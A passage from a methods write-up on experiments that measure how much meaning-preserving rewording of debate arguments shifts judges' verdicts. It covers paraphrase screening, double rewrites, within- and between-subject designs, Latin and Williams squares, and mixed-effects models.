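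| *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* | Instructions to AI agents | Three people each gave a yes-or-no judgement | 319 of 328 kept the meaning (97.3%) |
| Faghih and colleagues | Factual and mathematical questions | A language model and an automatic entailment test, then people on about 1,250 pairs | 92–98% agreement that the questions were the same |
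| Dev and colleagues | Answers and essays from three benchmarks | A language model, then a human reviewer | No human edits needed |

None of these studies reworded debate arguments. Errors are probably more likely with arguments than with questions, because a reworded argument must keep the same claim, reasons and level of confidence, while a reworded question only has to ask for the same thing.

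A failure rate of 3% is small enough for estimating an average shift, but it can badly distort an estimate of the largest shift. In a set of 1,000 edits, about 30 would change the meaning, and these are the edits most likely to move verdicts a long way. The highest ratio in the data could easily come from one of them, which would make the estimate of L too high.

Checking a small sample of rewrites gives limited reassurance too. Suppose 13 (5%) of the 262 rewrites that Li and colleagues accepted had changed the meaning. A random sample of 50 would still contain none of the 13 about 6% of the time. Finding no failures in 50 therefore rules out a failure rate much above 5%, but not one of 2 or 3%.

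Whether an edit passes also depends on the checkers' instructions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) had a language model score reworded tool descriptions from 1 to 5, mainly by whether an AI agent would still know which tool to use. None of the 50 rewrites of parameter descriptions scored 2 or lower, although the study notes that changes such as "standard deviation" to "variance measure" can shift meaning. A standard deviation of 3 is a variance of 9, so this change would be a serious error in an argument about statistics. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) was stricter, allowing annotators to accept a paraphrased question only if it "does not add, remove, or change key entities, relations, conditions" or the intended answer.

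Weng and colleagues had people rate six aspects of each policy separately, including how strong its commands were, which exceptions it allowed, and who had to justify an action. They gave an overall verdict only after rating all six, to keep a first impression from affecting the individual ratings. A similar list for debate could cover the claims, the reasons, the link between them, the debater's confidence, the scope of each claim, and any concessions to the other side.

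Weng and colleagues also included rewrites meant to change the meaning, such as "should avoid" in place of "must not". The annotators judged all six aspects unchanged in 30% of these. Weng and colleagues take the other 70% as evidence that the annotators can tell the two kinds of rewrite apart. But either the model often failed to change the meaning or the annotators often missed the change, and if they missed it, the 97% acceptance rate is weaker evidence that the equivalent rewrites preserved the meaning. One of the study's own examples of an equivalent rewrite turns "verified authorization" into "confirmed consent", although a court can authorize a disclosure without anyone's consent. Including a few edits with deliberate errors would show how often the checkers miss errors.

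The voting rule affects how many errors get through. Suppose each of three raters independently misses a change of meaning 30% of the time. A majority vote, as in *Hallucination-R1*, would accept 21.6% of the changed texts. Requiring unanimous acceptance, as in the study by Weng and colleagues, would accept only 2.7%. But if each rater also wrongly rejects 5% of good edits, requiring unanimity would discard about 14% of them, and a majority vote would discard less than 1%.

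### When screening removes the edits that matter

A screen that wrongly rejects good edits at random only wastes some work. However, a language model may be more likely to report a change of meaning when the new wording makes the argument sound stronger or weaker, and those edits are the most likely to shift verdicts.

Suppose 100 edits all preserve an argument's meaning, and 95 of them shift the verdict by 2 points while the other 5 shift it by 20. The average shift is 2.9 points and the largest is 20. If a model judge wrongly rejects ten of the edits, including all five with large shifts, the average falls to 2 points, a modest error, but the largest shift also falls to 2, a tenth of its true value.

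Checking the accepted edits cannot show whether good edits were wrongly rejected. Li and colleagues inspected 50 rewrites for bad edits that had passed, and they left the 23 rewrites that the model judges rejected out of the results. Some of those 23 may have been faithful paraphrases that would have changed the tested models' choices.

The problem is probably worse when the same model is used for several tasks. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and to judge whether they were equivalent, and it was also one of the 13 models they tested. The screen keeps paraphrases that GPT-4.1-mini classified as equivalent, so its own answers may look more stable than they would on an unscreened set. When they repeated the screening more strictly with several model judges, their conclusions did not change. This is some evidence that the choice of screen has little effect on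 average rates over many questions, but it does not show whether it affects the largest shift.

A safer procedure is for model judges to sort the edits into accepted and rejected, with people making the final decision. People check a random sample of the rejected edits as well as the accepted ones, and every edit they consider faithful goes to the judges of the debate. If the faithful edits that the models rejected move verdicts further than the ones they accepted, screening by models alone would have understated how sensitive the debate judges are to wording.

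After the experiment, raters can also recheck the edits that produced the largest shifts in verdicts, to see whether a change of meaning explains those shifts. The raters should not know the verdicts, and should see an equal number of edits that produced small shifts. Otherwise the experimenter will find errors only where correcting them makes L smaller.

### Why one paraphrase per argument is not enough

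An experimenter who tests only one paraphrase cannot tell whether a large shift in the verdict means that the argument is generally sensitive to wording or that the paraphrase was unusual. A small shift is also ambiguous, because another paraphrase might have moved the verdict much further.

Faghih and colleagues found this pattern in language models answering questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points under paraphrase, but for some models and datasets, up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Li and colleagues had only one rewrite per question. That was enough to check whether average choices stayed about the same, but not to measure how much the choice on a single question depends on its wording.

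Finding the largest shift requires many more versions. If one wording in 20 has a large effect, ten random paraphrases have a 40% chance of including such a wording, and 59 have a 95% chance. If only one wording in a thousand has the effect, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 paraphrases.

These figures assume that each paraphrase is drawn independently from all possible wordings, but a language model's paraphrases are not. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the three models' revisions moved the essays in the same direction, towards a region of the embedding space that contained no human-written essays. Human revisions were smaller and more varied. A thousand rewrites from one model may therefore cover only a narrow range of styles. Using different models, different prompts and some human writers would widen that range, and a model trained in persuasion would come closer to what a debater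 might write.

### One edit is several treatments

A model that rewords an argument usually changes its length, fluency and tone as well. If the judge's verdict then changes, any of these could be the cause.

Social scientists have the same problem when they use texts as experimental treatments, for example by showing voters different versions of a message. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), an early framework for this work, describes methods that discover the relevant features from the texts themselves. It warns that these methods can overfit, making a feature seem important only because of chance patterns in one dataset. An experimenter who notices that formal rewrites seem to win should therefore test this on new arguments.

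*The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of changing one feature of a text from the effect of giving readers a text with a different label, since the two texts may differ in other ways too. It also assumes that the treatment has no hidden versions, but an argument can be paraphrased in thousands of ways. The average shift in verdicts therefore covers only the paraphrases that a particular model and prompt produced, and a report of the shift should name the model and the prompt.

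When an edit changes two features of a text at once, one feature's effect can hide the other's. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had language models review academic papers that another model had rewritten to sound more or less confident. Each rewrite changed both hedges (words such as "may") and boosters (words such as "clearly"). To separate their effects, the researchers made targeted edits to the rewrites of 504 papers. All three reviewing models gave lower scores when hedges were added to the confident versions or boosters to the hedged versions. But one reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also gave lower scores when boosters were removed from the confident versions. For that reviewer, boosters helped confident papers and hurt hedged ones, which the original comparison could not have shown.

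Changing several features at once is less of a problem for L, which covers every meaning-preserving edit, whatever the reason for its effect. A debater can change length and fluency together, so the experimenter may want to test them together. However, adding or removing hedges may change the strength of a claim, in which case L doesn't cover the edit.

To find out which feature moves verdicts, an experimenter can vary one at a time. Dev and colleagues edit wording, length and layout separately. However, their long versions add explanation, which could count as a new reason in a debate, so length edits for debate should repeat or compress what is already there. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) provides a three-point scale for fluency, from barely usable text to text that reads like normal human writing. Raters could score both versions on such a scale, and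 the experimenter could then compare only versions with equal scores.

### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite

Another remedy is to compare two rewritten texts, so that both carry the rewriter's usual traces. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *RATE* for reward models, which predict human preferences and supply the reward in language model training.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a formal tone helps an argument. The original is informal and contains typing errors. A language model asked to make it formal also corrects the errors. The experimenter then asks the model to make the new version informal again. Suppose also that the effects of tone and corrections add together.

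| Version | Tone | Typing errors | Verdict probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Informal | Yes | 0.50 |
| Rewrite | Formal | No | 0.55 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Informal | No | 0.62 |

Formality hurts by 7 points when the two rewrites are compared (0.55 − 0.62). Comparing the formal rewrite with the original suggests that formality helps by 5 points, because that comparison also includes the 12-point gain from the corrections.

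Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the initial vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

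The proof that the method works needs two assumptions:

- **The side effects are the same in both directions.** This fails if the model adds reasons when it makes a text formal and deletes them when it makes the text informal. The extra reasons then appear on one side only, and the comparison counts them as an effect of tone.
- **The side effects simply add to the score.** Claude Sonnet 4.6's reaction to boosters breaks this assumption, since their effect depended on how much hedging surrounded them. Verdict probabilities also break it near 0 and 1. If corrections are worth 12 points at 0.50, they cannot be worth 12 points at 0.95.

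*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an alternative by Imai and Nakamura. They have a language model generate or reproduce the texts, then use its internal representation of them to estimate effects. This requires access to the model's internals, whereas rewriting twice requires only its output.

An ordinary paraphrase has no single feature to reverse, but the same idea applies. The experimenter can ask one model for two separate rewrites of an argument, treat one as the original, and measure s between them. Both have the model's style, so a difference in verdicts is more likely to come from the particular wording. The human original should stay in the experiment, because the difference in verdicts between it and the rewrites shows how much a debater gains by adopting the model's style.

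Each rewrite can change the meaning, so a rewrite of a rewrite needs checking against the original as well as the first rewrite. Rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice.

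## Should one judge read both versions, or should different judges read each?

Rewriting an argument takes very little time, but a person may need half an hour to read a debate and reach a verdict, so the supply of human judges limits most experiments on wording. In a between-subject design each judge reads one version, and in a within-subject design each judge reads both. A within-subject design needs far fewer judges, but the first reading may affect the second verdict.

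### How many judges does a second reading save?

A verdict for Alice counts as 1 and a verdict for Bob as 0, and σ² is the variance of verdicts in the pool. If the pool is evenly divided, σ² is 0.25. The estimated shift is the average verdict on the edited version minus the average verdict on the original.

With n different judges in each condition, each average has variance σ²/n. The two averages are independent, so their variances add:

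variance between subjects = 2σ²/n

Now suppose n judges each read both versions. Some of them lean towards Alice however she phrases her case, and this leaning cancels when the experimenter subtracts one of a judge's verdicts from the other. If r is the correlation between a judge's two verdicts, then

variance within subjects = 2σ²(1 − r)/n

For example, suppose the pool is evenly divided and r = 0.6. About 40% of judges choose Alice both times, 40% choose Bob both times, and 20% change their verdict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs a standard error (the square root of the variance) of about 3.6 points. That requires about 785 judges if each reads one version, but only 157 if each reads both. The number of readings falls less, from 785 to 314, because each of the 157 judges reads twice.

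A correlation of r = 0.6 may be optimistic. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, calculated a close equivalent of r for 30 outcomes from published social-science experiments. The median was 0.27, and 90% of the values were below about 0.54. With r = 0.27, the example needs 286 judges. However, r could well be higher for debates, because two paraphrases of one argument should get more similar verdicts than two opposing experimental treatments. A small pilot would give a rough estimate.

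### How can the first reading change the second verdict?

A judge who has spent half an hour on a debate may remember the verdict and repeat it. Suppose an edit truly shifts the verdict probability by 10 points, half the judges read the original first, and 40% of judges repeat their first verdict. Those judges show no change, so the measured shift is only 6 points. Repetition also raises r, which lowers the standard error with 157 judges from about 3.6 points to 2.8 and makes the too-small estimate look more precise.

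A judge who notices the edit may also guess that the experiment is about wording. The judge might then look for a reason to treat the versions differently, which would increase the measured shift, or stick to the first verdict to seem consistent, which would reduce it. Both are demand effects, in which people change their behaviour to suit what they think the experimenter wants.

A judge who reads both versions may compare them, even with no interest in pleasing the experimenter. Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, where people see the options together, from separate evaluation, where they see one option alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews studies in which this difference reversed people's preferences. In one study, students said what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a language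 called KY. One candidate had written more KY programs, and the other had better grades.

| How students saw the candidates | 70 programs, grades of 3.0 | 10 programs, grades of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) proposes this explanation, arguing that joint evaluation gives more weight to features that are hard to judge alone. A study of CD players supports it. Buyers' preference between two players reversed between separate and joint evaluation when they knew only that less sound distortion was better, but the reversal disappeared when they also knew the usual range of distortion.

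Length may matter more to judges who can compare two versions of an argument. A judge who reads only a 300-word version may never think about its length, but one who has just read the same argument in 150 words may find it padded. Reading both versions would then create an effect that does not appear when each judge reads only one. It could also suppress a real effect if the judge sees that both versions give the same reasons and decides that they deserve the same verdict.

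A judge in a real debate compares Alice with Bob, but normally sees only one wording of each debater's arguments. Training rewards the debaters based on that verdict, so the experiment should measure what judges do when they see one wording, even if seeing both would lead to wiser verdicts. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, an article about law and policy, argues that neither evaluating options together nor evaluating them separately is reliable, and that the right choice depends on the purpose.

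Showing the versions at different times only partly solves the problem. Hsee and colleagues point out that people may recall the earlier option and compare it with the later one.

### Experiments that compared the designs

Researchers long treated the choice as a trade-off between precision and bias. Survey researchers cite Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn's (2012) review of between-subject and within-subject designs, among other works, on demand effects. Measuring the size of the bias, however, requires running the same experiment both ways.

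Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking people once with asking them twice in six survey experiments. The effects were much the same, and asking twice gave considerably more precise estimates. However, only one of the six experiments was within-subject. It asked about 900 people whether they supported government spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor". In the others, people gave an opinion before and after a treatment.

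Liu and Zhang reanalysed the 453 people who answered both versions of the welfare question. The standard error was 0.070 points on a three-point scale when they used only the first answers, and 0.033 when they used both.

A much larger replication found some bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments on each of 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person answered once in two randomly chosen experiments and repeatedly in the other four. Effects were 20% smaller with repeated answers (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%), but standard errors were about half as large.

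Three of the six experiments were within-subject and varied the wording of a question. In these, asking twice reduced the effect by 15%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The reduction rises to 23% without one outlier, a question about the location of a clinic, for which asking twice made the effect 77% larger in one panel. Asking twice can therefore exaggerate an effect, although it shrank effects far more often.

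Putting more questions between the two answers did not help. Jordan and colleagues expected the extra questions to make people forget, but effects were very slightly smaller when the answers were further apart. The gaps in their surveys lasted minutes, not weeks, and people took part in other repeated experiments during the longer gaps, which may have influenced them.

The evidence on memory is more worrying for debate. In the three experiments that were not within-subject, Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed since the earlier question. Half of those who had changed their answer said it had stayed about the same. Repetition reduced effects by 54% among people who correctly reported whether they had changed, but by only 2% among the rest. Jordan and colleagues warn that these groups were not random, since the treatment affected who reported correctly. Still,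 we would expect this pattern if people who remember their first answer try to be consistent with it.

The direct evidence on demand effects is more reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This information did not change the results, and even paying participants to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently change them. The blog post *Hey, Participants in Survey Experiments Aren't Paying Attention* (2019) raises the possibility that this is merely because online participants are inattentive.

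### Do these results apply to long arguments?

The gain in precision probably applies, because it needs only a positive correlation between a judge's two verdicts. It is much less certain that the bias would also be small.

A debate is easier to remember than a survey question, which takes only seconds to answer. Judges read a debate for much longer, weigh reasons on both sides, and may have to explain their verdict. Conscientious judges may also think harder about why they are reading the same debate twice. Forgetful or careless participants seem less likely to let the first version influence their response to the second, but experimenters want attentive judges and so lose this protection.

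The three wording experiments also differ from a debate test in their edits, none of which was a pure paraphrase. One replaced women with racial minorities as the beneficiaries of a policy, and another moved a clinic from a quarter of a mile away to two miles away. People who noticed these changes had a good reason to answer differently, whereas a judge who notices a meaning-preserving edit has a good reason to give the same verdict. The reduction could therefore easily be larger than 20% for debates.

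The within-subject estimate can be more accurate despite its bias if the experiment is small enough. Suppose the true shift is 10 points and 20% of judges repeat their first verdict, which makes the within-subject estimate 2 points too low on average. With 157 judges, that estimate is typically off by about 4 points, and a between-subject estimate by about 8. Above roughly 2,000 judges, the between-subject design becomes more accurate because its error keeps shrinking while the 2-point bias remains. If 40% of judges repeat their first verdict, it becomes more accurate above about 550 judges.

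An underestimate matters more for the sensitivity constant than for most purposes, because it makes a protocol appear safer than it is.

### Can the analysis correct for the first reading?

If half the judges read the original first and half read the edited version first, anything that changes second verdicts equally in both orders, such as fatigue, cancels out. The effect of repetition remains, because it pulls each judge's second verdict towards the version they read first.

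Liu and Zhang define a carryover gap as the shift among second verdicts minus the shift among first verdicts. They prove that an estimate from both sets of verdicts is off by half this gap. In the example where 40% of judges repeat themselves, the first verdicts show the true shift of 10 points. The second verdicts show a shift of only 2 points, because 60% of judges show the 10-point shift and the other 40% show it in reverse (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2). The gap is 2 − 10 = −8 points, so the combined estimate is 10 − 4 = 6 points.

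Combining the verdicts whenever a test finds no gap is unreliable. With 157 judges, the standard error of the gap in this example is about 15 points, so the test would usually miss a gap of 8 points. Liu and Zhang show that, under conditions common in social science, an experiment large enough to detect a gap reliably could have detected the treatment effect from first answers alone. In their simulations based on the welfare experiment, the nominal 95% confidence intervals that researchers would report after such a test contained the true effect as little as 43% of the time.

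They recommend using the design to argue that the gap is small, and reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Across eight papers, the average gap was 35% of the combined estimate, and it would have had to be about 117% to make the average result insignificant. That is reassuring for a researcher who only wants to know which wording does better, but the size of the shift matters for L, and a gap of 35% makes the estimate wrong by about 18%.

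### Both conditions, but never the same argument twice

A mixed design avoids the problem by giving each judge the originals of some arguments and edited versions of others. For example, one group might read Alice's original argument about Bali and an edited argument about caffeine, while a second group reads the edited Bali argument and the original caffeine argument. No judge reads both versions of the same argument, so none can repeat an earlier verdict or compare the two wordings.

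The within-subject formula still gives the variance of the average shift over the two arguments, but r is now the correlation between a judge's verdicts on different arguments. That correlation is probably much lower, because it reflects only general habits, such as a tendency to side with whoever speaks first. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and the same target standard error as before, about 3.6 points.

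| Design | Each judge reads | r | Judges | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-subject | One version of one argument | none | 785 | 785 |
| Mixed | The original of one argument and an edited version of another | 0.1 | 353 | 706 |
| Within-subject | Both versions of one argument | 0.6 | 157 | 314 |

The mixed design needs fewer judges, mostly because each judge gives two verdicts. The total number of readings barely falls, but the design is still useful when recruiting and training judges is expensive.

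For any single argument, the mixed design is a between-subject comparison, because different people read the two versions. Measuring the shift on each argument with a standard error of 3.6 points still takes about 785 judges. But the same 785 judges can read ten arguments each, whereas using separate judges for each argument would take 7,850 people. Estimating the largest shift requires this precision on each argument, so the smaller number of judges needed to estimate an average shift can be misleading.

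When different judges read each version, the experiment can't estimate how one person's verdict on one argument changes. Suppose 60% of judges choose Alice on her original argument and 70% of other judges choose her on the edited version. The share of people who would change their verdict could be anything from 10%, if 10% switch to Alice and nobody switches away, to 70%, if 40% switch to her and 30% switch away.

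L is the same in both cases, so the difference matters mainly to someone who wants to select judges that are insensitive to wording.

Judges in a mixed design can still learn from one argument how to judge the next. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant whose score on an unfamiliar test was between 1,100 and 1,400. When students weren't told the range of possible scores, the highest score earned a rating only 0.7 points above the lowest on a ten-point scale. When they knew that 1,100 and 1,400 were the worst and best possible scores, the difference was 5.3 points. Reading several debates might teach judges what counts as long or technical, and so make them more sensitive to style. Experienced debate judges would have learned this too, so the effect is a problem mainly if the experiment is meant to represent novices.

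Judges may also guess the experiment's purpose from a series of arguments. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, an overview of the evidence from economics, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with this. Where doubt remains, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, suggest deliberately creating demand to see how much it matters. An experimenter could tell some judges to expect the edited arguments to be more convincing and others to expect the opposite. If the measured shift is 8 points in one group and 5 in the other, demand probably accounts for little of it.

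### Reading the other version weeks later

An experimenter who needs to know how individual judges' verdicts change can bring the judges back after several weeks to read the other version. The delay should weaken their memory of the wording, but they may still remember which side they chose, especially if the topic was striking or they had to explain their verdict.

During the delay, judges may also change their minds for other reasons, such as learning more about the topic or thinking differently on another day. Some judges therefore have to read the unchanged text twice, to show how often verdicts change without an edit.

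Some judges will not return to read the second version. As *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out, the expected gains in precision assume that the choice of design does not affect the sample size. If a quarter of judges drop out, the experimenter must recruit about 210 to get 157 pairs of verdicts. The judges who return may also be unusual, for instance because they found the debate easy or enjoyed it, so their average shift may differ from that of the original pool.

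None of these problems affect the verdicts from the first session, which form a complete between-subject experiment. An experimenter can run the mixed design in that session, estimate the shifts from it, and then invite a random subset of judges back to read the other versions. The first-session estimates remain valid even if few judges return or many remember their verdicts.

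## How should versions, orders and sides be counterbalanced?

In a mixed design, the experimenter has to decide which judges read which version of each argument. If the edited versions happen to go to judges who agree easily, or come late in the session when judges are tired, the measured shift will include those effects. Counterbalancing removes them by making each version occur equally often under each condition. In a debate experiment, that means balancing:

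- which version of each argument a judge reads;
- where the debate falls in the judge's session;
- which debater speaks first;
- which answer has the label A;
- whether the edited speeches argue for the true answer or a false one.

### How much do order and side matter?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the sequential format, the second debater reads the first debater's new argument before replying and also has the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, and a judge with no preference for either speaking position would give the second debater about half the wins. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more than half, which requires at least about 163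 wins, or 56%.

Part of this advantage may come from how the first debater chose its answer, rather than from speaking second. It chose after reading a description of the judge that was written to conflict with the model's own views. The models often chose the answer that the described judge would like, but the actual judge had instructions to be objective and didn't have that personality. First debaters may therefore have defended the less popular answer more often.

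Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with human judges, who were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But they used only four detective stories, and each story always had the same speaking order. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the other two. Even if order had no effect, choosing two of the four stories at random to have the true side speak first would pick the two easiest one time in six.

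The same experiment shows why both sides need editing. The table gives the share of judges who chose the first speaker.

| Who used a manipulative style | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

First speakers did 3.9 points worse with the manipulative styles than in the unedited debates, while second speakers did 21.1 points better. Liu and colleagues report the average of these two effects, an 8.6-point gain. An experimenter might have concluded that these styles do nothing after editing only the first speaker's arguments, or that they work extremely well after editing only the second speaker's. Only 72 judges read the unedited debates, so some of the difference could be chance.

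Labels can also affect verdicts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that language-model judges tended to choose answer A over answer B even after the arguments were swapped. An experimenter can cancel this preference by reversing the labels for half the judges.

Speaking order is harder to reverse. When debaters write each round's speeches simultaneously, the experimenter can show either speech first. In a sequential debate, the second speech answers the first, so swapping them would make the exchange incoherent. To reverse the order, the experimenter would have to run a new debate in which the other debater speaks first, and that debate would contain different arguments.

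Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied how much speaking order can change a discussion. In their debates, which had no judge, one strong language model and two weaker ones took turns speaking and then voted on an answer. The strong model had less influence, and the group was less accurate, when it spoke after the weaker models. Xu and colleagues point out that changing the order also changes what later speakers have to respond to. So in sequential debates, the experimenter should treat speaking order as a fixed feature of each debate and balance it across debates.

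### A design with 24 debates

Suppose each debate has four versions: the original (O), one with a few words changed (F), one with half the sentences reworded (H), and a complete rewrite (C). Only one side's speeches change. The experimenter writes four reading lists and gives each judge one of them. For the first four debates, the lists are:

| Debate | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
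| 1 | O | F | H | C |
| 2 | F | H | C | O |
| 3 | H | C | O | F |
| 4 | C | O | F | H |

This is a Latin square, a grid in which each version appears once in every row and once in every column. Five more blocks of four debates, built the same way, bring the total to 24. Each judge reads every debate once and each version six times, and a quarter of the judges read each version of each debate. If debate 3 is unusually hard, the difficulty affects all four versions. The same is true if a judge tends to side with whoever sounds more confident.

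Reading researchers use the same method on a larger scale. *OneStop*, a dataset of eye movements from 360 readers, used nine Latin squares to assign 54 paragraphs to six conditions, each combining one of two difficulty levels with one of three questions. The researchers shuffled the rows within each square so that the difficulty levels did not follow a pattern.

The edited side can speak first or second, and can be right or wrong, which gives four types of debate. The 24-debate design has room for six debates of each type, one in every block. Shuffling the types among the rows also prevents the same type from always occupying the first row, where judges with list 1 would read it only in its original wording.

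To balance position in the session, the experimenter rotates the six blocks so that each comes first for a sixth of the judges, second for another sixth, and so on. Four lists and six rotations make 24 schedules, so the number of judges should be a multiple of 24. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, a study in which people rated sentences in four conditions over six blocks, likewise needed participants in multiples of 24. Reversing the A and B labels for half the judges on each schedule doubles the required multiple to 48.

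### Williams squares

If judges read the four debates in numerical order, the original comes immediately after the complete rewrite in three of the lists and first in the other, so it never comes immediately after F or H. *Synergistic effects of action observation and object affordance on cortical excitability*, a protocol for a stroke study, uses the same set of orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC). These orders balance position, but B always comes immediately after A unless it comes first.

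A Williams square is a Latin square that also balances which condition comes immediately before which. In the 24-debate design, the experimenter can make one by having judges read debate 4 before debate 3. The lists become:

1. O, F, C, H
2. F, H, O, C
3. H, C, F, O
4. C, O, H, F

Each version now follows each of the other three exactly once. One square is enough for an even number of versions, but an odd number requires two, as in *Symptomatic Treatment of Vascular Cognitive Impairment (STREAM-VCI)*, a drug trial that ordered its treatments with Williams squares.

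Suppose a complete rewrite makes judges suspicious, so that in the next debate they are 6 points less likely to choose the side whose speeches vary. With the numerical order, the original comes right after the complete rewrite in three lists out of four, which lowers the original's average by 4.5 points and leaves the other versions unaffected. Every edit then looks 4.5 points more persuasive than it is. With the Williams order, O, F and H each lose 1.5 points, so the comparisons of F and H with the original are correct. The complete rewrite still looks 1.5 points too persuasive, because it never follows itself within a block. The experimenter can correct this by including the preceding version in the analysis.

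The square does not balance the transition from the last debate of one block to the first debate of the next. A short break between blocks should weaken any effect of the earlier debate on the later one.

### What balancing cannot repair

The correction works only if the preceding version has the same effect on whichever version comes next. Suppose judges who read a padded rewrite learn to notice padding. They become 6 percentage points less likely to choose the edited side if its next speech is also padded, but they judge an original speech as before. The measured shift then combines the effect of the edit with the effect of this learning, and rearranging the debates cannot separate the two.

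Williams squares also balance only the immediately preceding version. A judge who realizes in the third debate that the experiment is about wording may read the remaining 21 differently.

Each judge's first verdict is free of both problems, but there are too few first verdicts for a precise check. With 96 judges, 24 start with an original and 72 with an edited version. The standard error of the difference between these groups is about 12 points, so even a large distortion could go unnoticed.

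### Why arguments count as a sample

Suppose rewording shifts the verdict by +15 points on Alice's argument about Bali and by −5 on her argument about caffeine. With 10,000 judges, an experimenter could measure both shifts almost exactly. But their average of 5 points would be a poor estimate of the effect on arguments in general, because only two arguments were sampled and another two might have given −10 and 0.

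Herbert Clark raised this problem in 1973 for the words used in language experiments. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) complained that researchers still seldom allowed for it, despite many warnings. They recommend treating stimuli as a random factor, as researchers already do with participants.

Leaving out the variation between arguments and between paraphrases can easily produce false findings. Suppose rewording has no effect on average, but the true shift varies between arguments with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between paraphrases of the same argument with another 10. In an experiment with four debates, three paraphrases of each, and 384 judges, the standard error of the average shift is about 6.5 points. If the analysis leaves out both kinds of variation, the estimated standard error is only 2.9 points, and a significant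 effect appears about 37% of the time instead of 5%.

The main analysis by Liu and colleagues has no term for the story or the debate. Their significant result (p = 0.002) is therefore good evidence that other judges would respond similarly to the same 68 debates, but weaker evidence about debates on other stories. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli.

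Researchers rarely draw arguments at random from a complete list, but they can still treat them as a sample. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that a random effect reflects only that the researcher could have chosen other stimuli. But the conclusions extend only to similar arguments, so 24 debates about detective stories are weak evidence about debates on computer code.

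### The statistical model

Let p be the probability that judge i chooses the side whose speeches vary in debate j. Let E be 0 for the original and 1 for an edited version, and let k identify the paraphrase. A suitable model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + βE + uᵢ + vᵢE + aⱼ + bⱼE + wⱼₖE + controls

The left side is the log odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The terms on the right are:

- β₀, the starting point for an average judge and debate, and β, the average effect of editing;
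- uᵢ, the judge's general tendency to choose that side, and vᵢ, how far the judge's response to editing differs from the average;
- aⱼ, the strength of that side in the debate, and bⱼ, how far the effect of editing in that debate differs from the average;
- wⱼₖ, how far the effect of one paraphrase differs from the average for its debate;
- controls for speaking order, label, position in the session, the preceding version, and whether the edited side is right.

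The terms u, v, a, b and w are random effects. The model treats them as draws from distributions with a mean of zero and estimates the spread of each distribution instead of estimating each term separately. Judges and debates are crossed because every judge reads every debate. Paraphrases are nested in debates because each paraphrase belongs to only one debate.

The spread of b and w matters as much as β, because the average effect can be zero even when there are large shifts in both directions. An analysis that replaces E with edit size to estimate L needs the same random effects.

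### How many judges and how many arguments?

For planning, it is simpler to work in percentage points and assume that judges are evenly divided. Write m for the number of debates, J for the number of judges who read each one, τ for the standard deviation of the shift between debates, and ω for its standard deviation between paraphrases of the same debate. With three paraphrases per debate, the variance of the average shift is approximately

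τ²/m + ω²/(3m) + 13,333/(Jm).

The 13,333 comes from the variance in judges' verdicts. A single verdict has a variance of 2,500 in squared percentage points. In each debate, a quarter of the J judges read the original and three quarters read an edited version, so the variance of the difference is 2,500 × (4/J + 4/(3J)), or 13,333/J.

Only the last term shrinks as J grows. The table gives the standard error in percentage points, assuming τ and ω are both 10.

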